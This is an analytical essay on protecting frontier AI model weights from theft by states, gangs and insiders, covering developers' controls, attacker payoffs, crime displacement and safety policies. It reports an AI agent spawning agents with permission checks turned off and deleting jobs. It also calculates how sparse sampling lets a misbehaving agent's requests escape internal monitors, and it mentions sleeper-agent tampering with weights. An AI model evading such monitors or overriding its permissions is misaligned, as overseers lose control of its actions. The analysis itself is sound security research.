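The security team is mainly responsible for preventing theft because it controls the machines. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights, and several make stolen passwords less useful. Staff log in with physical security keys that won't work on a fake login page. Only company-managed devices can connect to systems that hold weights, and those systems refuse sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. The most powerful cloud accounts require a new login every hour.

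Other controls make it harder to move through the network or take the weights out of it. Employees' devices run only approved software. Anthropic separates its more sensitive networks from the rest, prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its perimeter, and limits how fast data can leave. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and an automated system searches the combined logs for unusual activity.

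These measures should frustrate a ransomware affiliate who has bought a password, but they are less reliable against a state that knows of a secret flaw in the software enforcing them.

A cloud provider sees attacks on thousands of customers, so it may recognize a method that the developer has never encountered. But it may be unable to tell an engineer from a thief who has taken over the engineer's session, because both send valid commands. The provider's own technicians also need monitoring.

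Colleagues matter most as guardians when the thief is an insider, and requiring a second employee to approve access makes that role formal. In Nevo's thought experiment, each of 50 employees has a 2 percent chance of being dishonest. If the system picks the approver at random, a thief will get another dishonest employee only about one time in 50. But if honest approvers also approve a fifth of requests without reading them, each request has about a 22 percent chance of success. A thief who makes five requests then has a 70 percent chance of getting at least one approved, unless somebody investigates the refusals.

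Careless approval is a realistic worry. Anthropic's employees often have to approve commands before its coding tool, Claude Code, runs them. The February report says this review appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and reviewers become inattentive. Approvers may take requests for weights more seriously because they are rarer and more obviously sensitive, but most of those requests will be innocent too.

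Police usually get involved after the theft. They can still deter an engineer with a career and a home in the country, as the Google case suggests, but they do much less to deter hackers abroad. An intelligence agency may be able to warn a developer before an attack begins, because it can spy on the attackers.

A state faces retaliation only if the developer discovers the theft, somebody identifies the state behind it, and the victim's government is willing to respond. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of retaliation is 12.5 percent. If the state values the weights at $500 million, has a 20 percent chance of success and pays a marginal cost of $1 million, its expected gain before retaliation is $99 million. Retaliation would therefore have to cost it about $792 million to make the theft unprofitable. Raising the chance of discovery to 100 percent would halve that figure, so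 better monitoring helps to deter states even when it can't prevent the theft.

### Why secure firms can look less safe

Woods and Böhme show in *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, that testing whether security works by simply comparing incidents at well-defended and poorly defended firms can give spurious results, in which more security appears to go with more harm. Firms spend more on security when they have something attackers want, and they still suffer more attacks than firms that attackers have little interest in.

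An invented example with 200 firms shows how this happens:

| Type of firm | Security | Number of firms | Chance of an incident in a year | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | Strong | 80 | 40% | 32 |
| Attractive | Weak | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Obscure | Strong | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| Obscure | Weak | 80 | 10% | 8 |

Strong security reduces the risk by a third for attractive firms and by half for obscure ones. Yet the 100 firms with strong security have 33 incidents, and the 100 with weak security have 20. A researcher who doesn't know which firms are attractive would conclude that strong security increases the risk. If all 200 firms had strong security, we would expect 45 incidents, compared with 70 if they all had weak security.

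Many firms buy better security after an attack, so a survey that asks about both security and past attacks will find that recent victims are well protected. Firms with good monitoring also notice more of their break-ins, so a firm that suffers five and notices four will report twice as many as a firm that suffers ten and notices two.

Woods and Böhme therefore want researchers to use a causal model that treats security as one of several hidden factors behind the harm and estimates each factor from what they can observe. They argue that studying harm alone "breeds fatalism," and that a causal model is most useful for finding out which security measures work.

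In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, the economist Neil Gandal and colleagues tried to correct for firms that buy security after an attack. They used a survey of Israeli firms by the country's statistics bureau and national cyber agency, which asked about 20 precautions. Their correction relied on an instrumental variable, which is something that makes firms take more precautions but has no other connection to whether they suffer an incident. They drew theirs from survey questions about a cybersecurity directive. If firms that took precautions because of the directive then had fewer incidents, the precautions were probably the reason.

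In the 2022 version of the study, 46 percent of 993 firms had suffered an incident in the previous twelve months. Four basic precautions cut the probability of an incident from 69 to 21 percent for firms that had substantial revenue and many workers but no significant internet presence, and that were not in a high-risk industry. The true benefit may be larger, because firms that invest little in security may not know they have had an incident.

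The correction depends on an assumption that nobody can fully test. A firm that pays attention to an official directive may also be better managed in ways the survey missed, and that alone could prevent incidents, though a threefold reduction is still hard to dismiss.

It is less clear how much this tells us about model weights. A criminal who fails at one Israeli firm can try the next, while a spy agency that wants a particular developer's newest model has few substitutes. Frontier developers also took the basic precautions long ago. The survey can't show how much safer a developer becomes by moving from SL3 to SL4, and RAND's estimates for those levels rest mostly on expert judgment. Governments have the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to the Atlantic Council's *Counting the costs*, policymakers can't describe how secure the digital world is or compare how much different policies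 reduce harm.

The puzzle also affects how we should read the public record on AI developers. A developer that reports many incidents may have poor security, or it may attract more attackers, monitor its systems more closely, or publish more of what it finds.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has since researched the two companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3."

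Anthropic disputed the characterization, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a serious limitation because an outsider can interview people and examine internet-facing systems, but can't easily check whether the limits on outgoing data work or how many employees can read the weights. The assessment could therefore be too harsh or too generous. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

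The ratings also describe whole companies rather than particular models, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) points out. A company could protect an unreleased model much better than the models it serves to millions of customers.

What Anthropic has published about itself makes the rating more believable. Its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL) is easy to confuse with RAND's, but ASL-3 and SL3 are different standards. When it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic described the standard as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. The February report says that ASL-3 leaves three groups out of scope:

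- state-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days
- sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines "sophisticated insiders" as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The term has little to do with skill and covers any engineer whose job involves those systems. These employees are the best placed to steal the weights. The second approval and the limits on outgoing data should hinder them, but Anthropic doesn't promise that these controls would be enough. RAND puts insiders in OC3, which SL3 is supposed to stop, so a program that meets ASL-3 could still fall short of SL3.

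### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Six months later, Anthropic again excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers who can chain together new zero-days. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's account of the 186-page document, the company said that neither it nor any other frontier developer could yet stop these attackers. Anthropic's claim about itself deserves more weight than its claim about competitors, because it is an admission against the company's interest and Anthropic can't inspect competitors' systems.

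The August report lists the same ten kinds of control as the February one. The controls may have improved since then, but Anthropic withheld caveats about six of them without saying which six. Withholding this information is reasonable because it would interest an attacker, but without it outsiders can't tell how much protection the controls provide.

Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect because it keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and because AI improves attackers' skills faster than defenses mature. It also expects stricter customer checks and defenses against distillation to make theft more attractive by comparison.

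The incidents in the report are better evidence about detection than its list of controls. In one, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of servers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and no automated system monitored the employee's use of AI or the agents. One of the agents then deleted a large number of other jobs, apparently by mistake, which is how Anthropic found out. Copying weights deletes nothing, so an equally unmonitored theft might give nobody a reason to investigate.

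Anthropic's monitors also check only a sample of some internal AI traffic. They sample 0.2 percent of one category, which includes many of the requests in which a model uses tools. If a misbehaving agent needed 100 suspicious requests to reach the weights, and the monitor sampled each one independently, the chance of it examining at least one would be only 18 percent. At a sampling rate of 5 percent, the chance would be more than 99 percent. The monitor would still have to flag the request as suspicious. An employee of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

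In April, a few contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Claude Mythos Preview. (This may be the same incident as the online forum's access.) The key had worked for weeks before Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then closed off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights. The contractors' platforms had also run for almost a year without the filters that block biological misuse, and the setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged.

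These failures come from Anthropic, the developer that has published a long account of its own mistakes, so they don't show that it is worse than its competitors. They do suggest that monitoring can fail without anyone noticing, and that a developer shouldn't treat a lack of alarms as proof that nothing has happened.

Anthropic is also testing much stricter isolation. Its *Previous goals* records that in May 2026 the company doubted that cutting its networks off from the outside would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had run work in prototype isolated environments to measure how much they slowed its staff, but it hadn't focused on the physical security that such a network would also need.

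### Former intelligence officers on the payroll

Both companies have hired people who used to catch or recruit spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency (NSA). The company's offices have turnstiles, "tented spaces," and separate areas for public and private meetings.

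Anthropic has hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, sits on its national security advisory council. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might pressure employees after they join.

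A former intelligence officer knows how spies looking for recruits find an unhappy engineer, and how to recognize a false work history. That knowledge helps against the insiders that Anthropic's security standard doesn't cover, but it does little against a hacker with a zero-day exploit.

Even good screening will mostly flag innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose 5 of a company's 5,000 employees work for a foreign government, and its checks flag 80 percent of spies and 2 percent of everyone else. The checks will find four spies and wrongly flag about 100 honest employees. A company that treats everyone flagged as a suspect will lose good staff, and colleagues may stop reporting odd behavior if they expect a report to ruin someone's career. The burden could also fall unevenly, since the share of defendants of Chinese descent rose sharply in American espionage cases.

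### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

Much less is public about how well other developers guard their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 of the companies whose policies it compared in August 2025 cover the security of model weights. It also lists nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose policies define dangerous capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. These policies describe what companies intend to do, so comparing them doesn't test the companies' defenses.

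According to Constantin, Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This reduces the number of people who could plant a device or overhear a conversation, but it would not stop someone from reaching the weights over a network.

Google has run large data centers for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic, and it can act as both developer and cloud provider, so it may need to trust fewer outsiders. These are reasons to expect better protection, but they don't replace an assessment of its security. Ding's uploads continued for almost a year, which shows that Google's monitoring of documents had a serious gap at the time. xAI belongs to SpaceX, which has experience protecting military technology, but no public evidence shows whether that experience extends to xAI's models.

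None of METR's nine companies is Chinese. Developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish the weights of many of their best models, so they have little to protect once a model is released. A foreign intelligence service or a domestic rival might still want their unreleased models. The Chinese government may help guard them, but outsiders know too little to judge how secure they are.

### What governments can add

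Governments have information that companies can't legally collect. An intelligence agency might learn from an intercepted message that a foreign unit has begun studying a particular AI developer, or find that developer's passwords on a server the attackers control. Nevo and colleagues thought a developer would probably need this kind of help to reach SL5.

Some of the information can be public, like the American agencies' warning about distillation, which Townsend (2026) covered in September in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. But attackers can read a public warning too and change their methods. A classified briefing can be more specific, though it is of limited use if the engineers who have to fix the problem lack the clearance to hear it.

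Governments can also vet people more thoroughly than employers can, using intelligence files and foreign travel records. But American security clearances take time and generally go only to citizens, while AI developers employ many researchers from abroad. A developer might ask for government vetting only for the few dozen people who can access the weights, and accept less thorough vetting for everyone else.

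A small version of this arrangement already exists. Anthropic's February report describes Claude Gov, a set of models that run on Amazon's cloud systems for secret and top-secret work. Every user has at least a Secret clearance and works on a government-approved network. Serving a limited number of cleared officials is much easier than running a research laboratory under the same rules, so Claude Gov is only modest evidence that a whole developer could work this way. Anthropic also said that it didn't monitor how these customers used the models, so moving a model behind a government's defenses can mean losing the developer's oversight.

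Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Regulation would address a weakness in relying on developers' self-interest. A stolen model could harm people who have no connection with the company, and the company has little financial reason to prevent that harm.

But governments don't always protect their own secrets. On December 4, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching the systems of several American agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. According to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the attackers used an AI tool called Artex, which can automate attacks on many organizations. If the suspicion is correct, cleared staff and decades of experience were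 not enough to keep them out. A developer that gives an agency a detailed description of its defenses would be creating a second copy that a spy could steal.

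## Which developers face which attackers

To predict which attackers a developer will face, we have to weigh its model's value, accessibility and guardianship together, separately for each kind of attacker. Thieves may ignore a poorly guarded model that nobody wants and go after a well-guarded one that is valuable enough to be their best target.

No published study appears to have mapped which attackers each kind of AI developer faces. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, multipliercg's guide for people who might work on the problem, lists mapping threat actors and their likelihoods as a project newcomers could take on. The table below is therefore an original synthesis of the evidence on criminals, spies and AI companies. Each rating is a rough judgment of how much a developer should expect that kind of attacker to deliberately target its weights. "Insiders acting alone" steal for their own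 profit, career or beliefs. The table counts insiders recruited by a gang or state under the recruiter.

| Developer | Amateurs | Criminal groups | Rival developers | States | Insiders acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab with an unreleased model | Low: they would enjoy the fame but could not run the model | Low to moderate: a very large ransom, but a small chance of getting in | Moderate: months of progress, at the risk of sanctions and lawsuits | Very high: no substitute exists, and punishment is unlikely | Moderate: researchers need access for testing, but monitoring deters most |
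| Closed developer some months behind | Low: free models are about as good | Moderate: it can pay a ransom and may have weaker defenses | Low: distillation gives much of the benefit for less | Moderate: an easier second choice | Low to moderate: less fame and fewer buyers |
| Small firm with a specialized model, such as one for biology | Low to moderate: they could run it at home, but few know it exists | Moderate: often by chance, through an exposed server or a stolen password | High for a direct competitor: the model may be the firm's main advantage | Moderate, or high if the model has military or industrial uses | Moderate to high: most of the staff can read the files, and a competitor may hire them |
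| Open-weight developer before release | Low: the files will soon be free | Low: a threat to publish them means little | Low: a head start of a few weeks | Low to moderate: a short lead, or a chance to tamper with the model | Low to moderate: leaking early is easy and can seem harmless |
| Cloud host or vendor holding others' weights | Low to moderate: automated scans find any exposed server | Moderate: they attack hosts anyway, usually for other data | Low: a break-in would make enemies of the host's other customers | High: one break-in may reach several developers' models | Moderate: administrators have wide access but may not know which files matter |

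The rating for states attacking the leading lab is made with the most confidence. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that China would want unreleased models for its armed forces, its hackers and its own AI research. It also suggests Chinese developers could distill a stolen internal model into smaller models that are cheaper to run. This partly answers the objection that a country short of chips could run few copies of a stolen frontier model, although the smaller models would be less capable and would take computing power to train.

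An open-weight developer has little to fear from theft, but an intruder could alter its weights before release, and everyone who downloaded them would get the altered version. The same article mentions experiments with "sleeper agent" models, which appear harmless in testing and misbehave later. Altering weights is sabotage rather than theft, but it requires similar access, so the developer still has a reason to guard the files until release. If it publishes a small model and keeps its best one private, the private model belongs in one of the closed rows.

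A cloud host has less reason than the developer to protect a model. If the weights leak, the host may lose a customer, but the developer loses what its business depends on. Hosts also attract attackers who aren't after weights, as Hugging Face apparently did in July.

### Three developers in numbers

Under the payoff formula, pV − C − qF, the same developer can be the best target for a state and the worst for a gang. The inputs below are invented and assume that the state reuses tools it already has, the gang wants a ransom, and the smaller companies have weaker defenses.

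| Attacker and target | Value (V) | Chance of success (p) | Cost (C) | Expected penalty (qF) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, leading lab | $500 million | 10% | $4 million | $1 million | $45 million |
| State, closed developer some months behind | $50 million | 30% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $13 million |
| State, small biology firm | $20 million | 60% | $0.8 million | $0.2 million | $11 million |
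| Gang, leading lab | $50 million | 2% | $2 million | $1 million | −$2 million |
| Gang, closed developer some months behind | $10 million | 10% | $0.6 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Gang, small biology firm | $2 million | 40% | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $0.6 million |

The state and the gang rank the three developers in opposite orders. The state would attack the leading lab first, even though it has the best defenses, because its weights are so valuable. The gang would lose money attacking the leading lab and do best by attacking the biology firm.

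But the gang can also attack companies outside AI. If it could net $0.7 million in the same time by extorting one of them, it would leave all three developers alone.

### Which inputs change the order

Costs hardly affect the state's first choice of target. To drop to second place through cost alone, the leading lab would have to make the attack nine times as expensive, at more than $36 million. It would also drop to second place if it cut the state's chance of success from 10 percent to below 3.6 percent, or if the value of its weights fell below $180 million, which could happen if a good free model came out.

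The state's second choice is much less certain. The biology firm ranks above the closed developer if its model is worth more than about $23 million to the state, rather than $20 million. Nobody can estimate V that precisely, so their order is close to a guess. A state with a large drug industry or a weapons program might easily value the biology model at several times that figure, but the model would have to be worth about $77 million to displace the leading lab as the first choice.

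The gang is far more sensitive to costs than the state. If AI tools cut C to a tenth for every target, the closed developer becomes a slightly better target for the gang than the biology firm, with an expected payoff of $0.74 million against $0.69 million. The leading lab still isn't worth attacking, because the expected penalty of $1 million cancels out the entire expected ransom. The same cut in costs doesn't change the state's ranking of targets.

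Better skills would help the gang more than lower costs. If AI raised the gang's chance of success against the leading lab from 2 to 8 percent and changed nothing else, the expected payoff would rise to $1 million and the lab would become its best target. A leading lab that has worried only about states should watch for signs that AI is improving ordinary criminals' skills as well as lowering their costs.

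### Near substitutes and the weakest holder

A thief may not need the best model. If two attacks cost about the same, the thief will prefer the one with the higher pV, the probability of success times the model's value to the thief. A weaker model is therefore the better target when its poor protection raises the chance of success enough to outweigh its lower value.

Suppose developer A is six months ahead of the best free model and developer B is three months ahead. If both leads shrink steadily, B's starts about half as large and lasts half as long, so B's weights are worth about a quarter as much to a thief. The thief will choose B only if B is more than four times as easy to steal from.

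That comparison applies to a rival developer or a government that wants to be ahead. Other thieves only need a model that is good enough for a particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network. Every model above that level is worth roughly the same to them, so they will take the least protected one.

Suppose a thief would accept a model from any of three companies, and the chances of a successful theft are 5, 5 and 40 percent. The thief goes to the third company. If the first company spends heavily and cuts its risk from 5 to 1 percent, the third is still the thief's best target.

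The result is similar if the thief tries all three. Assuming the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one model is about 46 percent. The first company's improvement lowers that chance only to 44 percent. If the third company cut its own risk to 5 percent instead, the chance would fall to 14 percent. The first company has still protected its own business but done little to keep a model of that kind away from the thief.

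Copies of the same model are perfect substitutes, so the least secure holder matters even more when a developer shares its weights with a host. Suppose the state has a 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from the leading lab's own network and a 25 percent chance of stealing them from a host at the same cost. Targeting the host raises the state's expected payoff from $45 million to $120 million. A developer that tests only its own defenses would miss most of that danger.

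### Does crime move elsewhere?

All this assumes that a thief who meets better security goes elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. In ordinary crime, many offenders don't go elsewhere. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, and concluded that displacement is the exception.

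The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that researchers checked for displacement 572 times in these evaluations and found it in 26 percent of the checks. In 27 percent they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell at places or targets that the project hadn't protected. In a subset of 13 studies that allowed a fuller comparison, the amount of crime that moved to another place was on average smaller than the reduction.

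The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. The checks may also have missed some displacement, since an offender who moves to another city or switches to internet fraud won't appear in the local figures.

The averages cover several kinds of displacement, and some are more relevant to weight theft than others:

| Kind of displacement | Checks | Share that found it | What it would mean for weight theft |
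|---|---|---|---|
| To another target | 80 | 33% | Attacking a different developer |
| To another method | 49 | 22% | Bribing an employee after hacking fails |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | Waiting for the next model or a lapse in security |
| To another offense | 140 | 26% | Distilling the model, or extorting money with other data |
| To another place | 272 | 23% | Little, because hackers can work from anywhere |

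Clarke and Weisburd's *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* gives two reasons why protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others. Offenders often don't know how far the new protection extends, and they overestimate how much less worthwhile the crime has become. An amateur who hears that one AI company has tightened its security may well assume that the others have too. An intelligence agency is less likely to make that mistake because it can probe each company's security.

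Car theft is a closer comparison, since thieves could choose between protected and unprotected cars. Germany required anti-theft devices from 1961, and manufacturers mostly chose steering locks. In *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*, Webb notes that a later British agreement covered only new passenger cars, which left thieves many older cars without locks. Overall, Webb found that the locks reduced theft, particularly by people who wanted a car only for a short time. These thieves resemble hackers who would steal a model for fun but give up if it proved difficult.

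Farrell and Brown (2015) found a similar pattern in the later fall in car theft. Attempted thefts fell later than completed ones, which suggests offenders kept trying for a while before giving up. Crime by adolescents fell disproportionately, as one would expect if better security deters beginners most. Farrell and Brown also cite research that found little or no displacement from better car security.

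### Why states may be different

None of this research was about governments. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, are familiar with other targets or methods, and have suitable opportunities nearby. Career criminals are more likely than casual ones to find new targets or learn new skills, and people who steal for money look for crimes that pay about as well.

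A state that wants frontier AI fits this description closely. It can keep trying for years, its hackers and recruiters know several methods, and it can easily find the few companies with comparable models. An attack tool that works on one company's cloud platform may also work on another's. The reassuring averages therefore describe amateurs and opportunistic gangs better than they describe states.

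A state that wants one particular model can't switch to another target. If one method fails, it may wait or try another, such as approaching an engineer after a failed hack. Protecting one route therefore has little effect unless the developer also protects the others.

Even partial displacement can cancel the benefit to everyone else. Suppose attackers make ten attempts on a developer, each with a 10 percent chance of success, so we expect one theft. The developer then cuts that chance to 2 percent. Five attempts continue and five move to a less secure rival, where each has a 20 percent chance. Expected thefts fall to 0.1 at the developer but rise from zero to 1 at the rival, so the total rises from 1 to 1.1. If the displaced attackers had given up, the total would have fallen by 90 percent.

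The harm could still be smaller if the rival's model is less dangerous. But a government that wants to keep a certain ability out of foreign hands should focus most on the least secure company whose model has it, which may not be the most famous one.

### Other ways to profile attackers

RAND's scale combines an attacker's staff, money, time and tools into a single class. A newer taxonomy, from a master's project at Tsinghua University titled *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), rates attackers separately on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the relevant field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and each of the others has five, which allows 12,500 profiles.

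Separating the attributes reveals attackers who fall between RAND's classes. One of Zhang's two examples is a criminal group of five people with $50,000 to $1 million and a time horizon of one day to one week. Its budget would fit OC3, but an OC3 group has twice as many people and far more time. At one megabyte per second, the criminal group could copy a 14-gigabyte biology model in about four hours, but a frontier model would take 23 days, which is longer than the group has.

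Zhang based the time tiers partly on investigations by the security company Mandiant. In 2025, the median intruder spent 14 days inside a network before being detected, and about 39 percent of intrusions lasted more than a month. A thief copying a frontier model slowly would have to stay hidden for longer than the typical intruder. The figures cover all kinds of intrusions, so a careful spy may well go undetected for longer than the median.

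The other example is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone, knows microbiology, has access to a university laboratory and can spend less than $1,000. This person could be very dangerous with the right model but would have little chance of stealing one from a frontier developer. Zhang wrote the taxonomy for developers who are deciding whether to publish a model's weights and need to know what people could do with them. It describes what attackers can do, so it can help estimate p and C, but it doesn't cover V or which company attackers would target.

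Zhang also found that the safety policies of 12 developers describe attackers very differently. Google DeepMind argues in its policy that the people who would gain the most help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be as capable of theft as RAND's OC3 groups. That is plausible if they have to steal the model themselves, but less reassuring if an insider or a more skilled group steals the weights and publishes them, because the people Google DeepMind describes could then download them.

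Most other profiling tools describe attackers after an attack. ATT&CK, a widely used catalog from the nonprofit MITRE, records methods hackers have used in real incidents. The Diamond Model links the attacker, tools, infrastructure and victim of a particular intrusion. STIX, a format for sharing threat information, has labels for 12 types of attacker, including criminals and terrorists. Zhang points out that tools that catalog past behavior are less suited to profiling people who have not yet acted.

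### Where the table could be wrong

Nobody can check the ratings against past thefts, because the public record is so sparse that it is consistent with many theories about who attacks whom.

Counting attempts would give a quicker test. Suppose the table implies that states attack a leading lab three times as often as a closed developer some months behind, and a skeptic thinks they attack both equally often. If the two companies pooled their records and found 20 attempts by states, we would expect about 15 against the lab if the table were right and 10 if the skeptic were. If the skeptic were right, there would be only about a 2 percent chance of seeing 15 or more. However, the lab may detect a larger share of the attacks against it, which would bias the test, and investigators may be unable to tell whether an intruder wanted weights or something else.

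Another weakness is that the table rates targets as attackers would choose them in advance, but their aims can change once they are inside a network. Suppose a gang accidentally gets into the leading lab's network with a password it bought for another purpose. Its chance of stealing the weights rises from 2 to 20 percent, and the remaining cost falls to $0.5 million. With the same $50 million ransom and $1 million expected penalty, its expected payoff rises from −$2 million to $8.5 million, which makes the lab the most attractive of the three targets instead of the least.

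States also change their aims. A government that is content with free models might want a closed one if the free releases stopped, or if a company announced a new ability with military uses. A developer should therefore revise its row whenever a comparable free model comes out or its next model gains an important new ability. The ratings also understate the risk from old intrusions, because a spy who entered the network for business secrets can later be ordered to take the weights.

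The most serious objection is that a powerful state may not have to choose between developers. It would expect to gain from attacking any of the three in the example, and RAND thinks the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. MeriTalk reports that six Chinese companies have been accused of distilling models from four American developers, which gives this view some support. But distillation is so much easier than a break-in that this is weak evidence that anyone would break into every developer at once.

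For states, the ratings are better read as predictions of how much effort they would put into an attack than of whether they would attack. A developer in the "moderate" column might face a routine operation, while the leading lab might face the best hackers, recruited insiders and repeated attempts. Even the richest states reserve their OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so their order of preference still affects which developers face one.

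If states do attack everyone, deterrence could help all developers at once, which one company's security can't do. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI as the top priority. In the worked example, a threat that added $15 million to the state's expected penalty for each attack would make the closed developer and the biology firm unprofitable to attack. Attacking the leading lab would still be worth an expected $30 million to the state, and the hackers who had been working on the other two could help attack it.

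## How much security each developer needs

A developer can choose a security level by asking how much harm its model could do in the wrong hands, which is where AI companies' policies mostly begin. It can also start by asking who would try to steal the model, as an analysis of value, accessibility and guardianship does. The two approaches usually give the same answer, because the most dangerous models also tend to be the most useful to a thief, but there are important exceptions.

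### Where the two approaches disagree

A closed model that designed computer chips better than any other would need SL4 because of who would be likely to steal it. Semiconductors were the most frequent target in Kao and Tadepalli's espionage cases, and a state with its own chip industry could use the model at once. If the model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon or automate AI research, it would cross none of the usual danger thresholds, and a policy based on those thresholds might require very little protection for it.

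Under a capability threshold, a chatbot that could help a novice make a known biological weapon would need strong protection, even if anyone could download an equally capable model. But in that case hardly anyone would bother to steal the chatbot, and guarding it would not stop a terrorist from getting the same help from the downloadable model.

The expected harm from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm it would do. Capability thresholds mostly measure the harm, and attacker analysis mostly measures the chance, so a developer needs both. Thresholds are easier to apply, because a developer can test its own model but has to guess what a foreign intelligence agency wants. But a threshold can only show that a model needs protection, and how much it needs depends on which attackers the protection is meant to stop.

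### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, uses capability thresholds and then separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Three of its thresholds concern theft:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
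| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly in line with SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research | Research on extreme security, and central records of all critical AI development | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

Anthropic says the exact level of security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who are not "bound by a credible governance regime." Developers that had all joined such a regime would not need to guard against theft by one another.

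Anthropic doesn't promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. Its older policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company now argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace. But it says that if it had a clear lead with a model that can automate research, it would delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained.

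The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic should be trying very hard to do at least what it wants everyone else to do. This objection is stronger for weight security than for pausing, because a leading lab that protects a model with no close substitute keeps that model from thieves whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's argument works better for a developer whose competitors have equally good models, because a thief can steal from one of them instead.

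When a standard is defined by the attackers it covers, a company can weaken it by changing the list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an Anthropic policy in which ASL-3 covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic used a footnote in May 2025 to widen the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It activated ASL-3 for the first time about a week later.

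Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Sella Nevo complained in an essay for IFP that the framework committed OpenAI to no concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that make biological terrorism more likely.

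OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, applies its risk assessments to models the company has released. The assessments cover internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading oversight, even though thieves have the most to gain from unreleased models.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version recommends SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Nevo criticized the use of SL2 in an earlier version because SL2 is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. As with Anthropic, the recommendations are for the whole field, and whether Google DeepMind follows them may depend on what other developers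 do.

### What the law requires

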